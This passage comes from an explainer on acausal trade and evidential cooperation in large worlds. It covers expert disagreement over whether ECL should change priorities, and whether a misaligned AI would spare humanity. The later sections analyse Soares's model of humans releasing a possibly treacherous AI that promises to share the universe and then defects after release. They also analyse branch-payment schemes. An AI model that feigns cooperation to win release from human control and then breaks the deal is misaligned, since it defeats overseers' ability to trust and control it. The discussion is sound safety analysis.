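Voting usually doesn't meet the definition of acausal trade. Voters see polls, hear campaigns and talk to one another, and supporters of the same candidate want the same result, so they exchange nothing. A citizen who thinks "if I stay at home, people like me will too" is using the evidential reasoning behind acausal trade, but is not trading. Habits such as queuing or keeping promises are even further from the definition, because people learn them from others and face consequences for breaking them.

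### Should anyone act differently now?

According to Treutlein, Oesterheld argues that campaigning for one's own moral views could become pointless, because the decision to campaign is evidence that agents with opposing views are campaigning too, and the efforts may cancel out. If the gains from cooperation are vast, it also becomes more important that AI systems share humanity's considered views on decision theory and evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

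Other proponents give similar advice. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* starts from the principle that we should benefit the values of people whose decisions might correlate with ours. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* recommends making advanced AI systems cooperative toward other value systems, whether or not the AIs share our goals, and taking a more pluralistic attitude to morality. It adds that the effort must be genuine, since a half-hearted attempt would be evidence that others elsewhere are also making half-hearted attempts.

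The FAQ collects some estimates of how much this matters:

- Oesterheld thinks that acting on ECL is worth as much to his values as multiplying his resources, and those of like-minded agents linked to him, by 1.5 to 5.
- Finnveden estimates that ECL makes the case for building AI that benefits other value systems 1.5 to 10 times stronger.
- Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that learning all the answers about ECL would be worth 5–10% as much as learning all the answers about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend. He later thought that some of the figures behind this guess were too low.

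These are rough personal judgements, some from conversations and emails, and according to the FAQ, no detailed study is known. Finnveden's figure is also a multiplier, so it can show that the work is important only if the work already had substantial value.

Buhler agrees "100%" that humans should take part in ECL in theory, but he denies that this should change their priorities. To act on it, a person would need to know which values the linked agents hold, in what proportions, and what would serve them. He thinks finding out would take simulations detailed enough to track tiny influences such as a person's mood, and that the effort could outweigh the gain. Anyone who guessed would be more likely to give something up for nothing than to benefit.

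Proponents answer that one can choose actions that benefit a wide range of values without knowing their exact proportions. This makes the advice easier to follow, but also harder to tell apart from ordinary advice to cooperate.

Critch holds that, on most common views of AI safety, acausal considerations are "not particularly dominant". In his view, they slightly strengthen the case for values that many people already endorse, such as honesty, nonviolence and mercy, but they don't solve the problem of AI safety or make it less important. He and Oesterheld can therefore recommend much the same conduct while disagreeing about whether ECL should change what anyone works on.

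Acting on ECL also has risks. Work on making AI systems cooperate acausally could take effort away from alignment, and Treutlein warns that promoting ECL could worsen other risks from advanced AI.

### Would a misaligned AI spare humanity?

Some people infer from acausal trade that an AI with goals hostile or indifferent to ours would leave us part of the universe. Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, even asked whether such theories, which include FDT and UDT, are "our final failsafe".

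In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares rejects the belief that agents who follow these decision theories are friendly to one another. One example he gives is the suggestion that an AI that wants only paperclips might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies for game-theoretic reasons. He argues that such an agent cooperates only when cooperation gets it more of what it wants, so humans must have something to offer.

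Suppose humans can decide whether to release an AI, and want half the universe in return. They inspect its code, don't fully understand it, and estimate a 50% chance that it will keep the deal. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which may sound better than their prospects with the next AI. Soares argues that people who reason this way will die. They would also release many treacherous AIs that look the same to them, so an AI gains nothing by keeping the deal.

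The decision to release the AI has to depend on what it will actually do. Suppose humans predict this correctly with probability *a* and release the AI only if they expect it to give up half the universe. An AI that will do so can then expect 0.5*a* of the universe, and one that won't can expect 1 − *a*. Giving up half is better for the AI only when *a* is above two-thirds. Even then, the AI must be the kind of agent that keeps its side of the deal after release, when an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) would see no reason to.

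The requirement is easier to meet if humans ask for less. If they asked for only 1% of the universe, *a* would need to be only slightly above a half. This is one reason to separate the claim that an AI would share generously from the claim that it might give up a very small amount.

Some people defend only the smaller claim that a misaligned AI could use a tiny fraction of its resources for what living humans want. One critic of Soares agrees that decision theory won't get us a large share of the universe, but thinks his arguments fail against this smaller claim. In one version, humans in quantum branches where humanity succeeded in aligning its AI give a little of their universe to the misaligned AI's goals if they predict that it spares the humans in its own branch.

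Suppose humanity succeeds in a share *s* of the branches, and sparing people costs a misaligned AI a fraction *c* of its resources. If the successful humans pay a fraction *x* of theirs, the AIs gain overall when

*sx* > (1 − *s*)*c*.

If *s* is 10% and *c* is a billionth, *x* only has to exceed nine billionths. If humanity succeeds in one branch in a million, the minimum *x* rises to about 0.1% of everything the successful humans have.

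The calculation assumes that the AI cares about what happens in other branches, and that the successful humans can work out what it wants and does and choose to use their resources this way. A related proposal relies on beings who might be simulating our world and could reward the AI for sparing us. Opponents doubt that enough of these beings would care about us in particular, when they could reward the AI for doing something else. Humans in neighbouring branches have a more obvious motive, but they may be too rare or too poor at prediction to make the offer credible.
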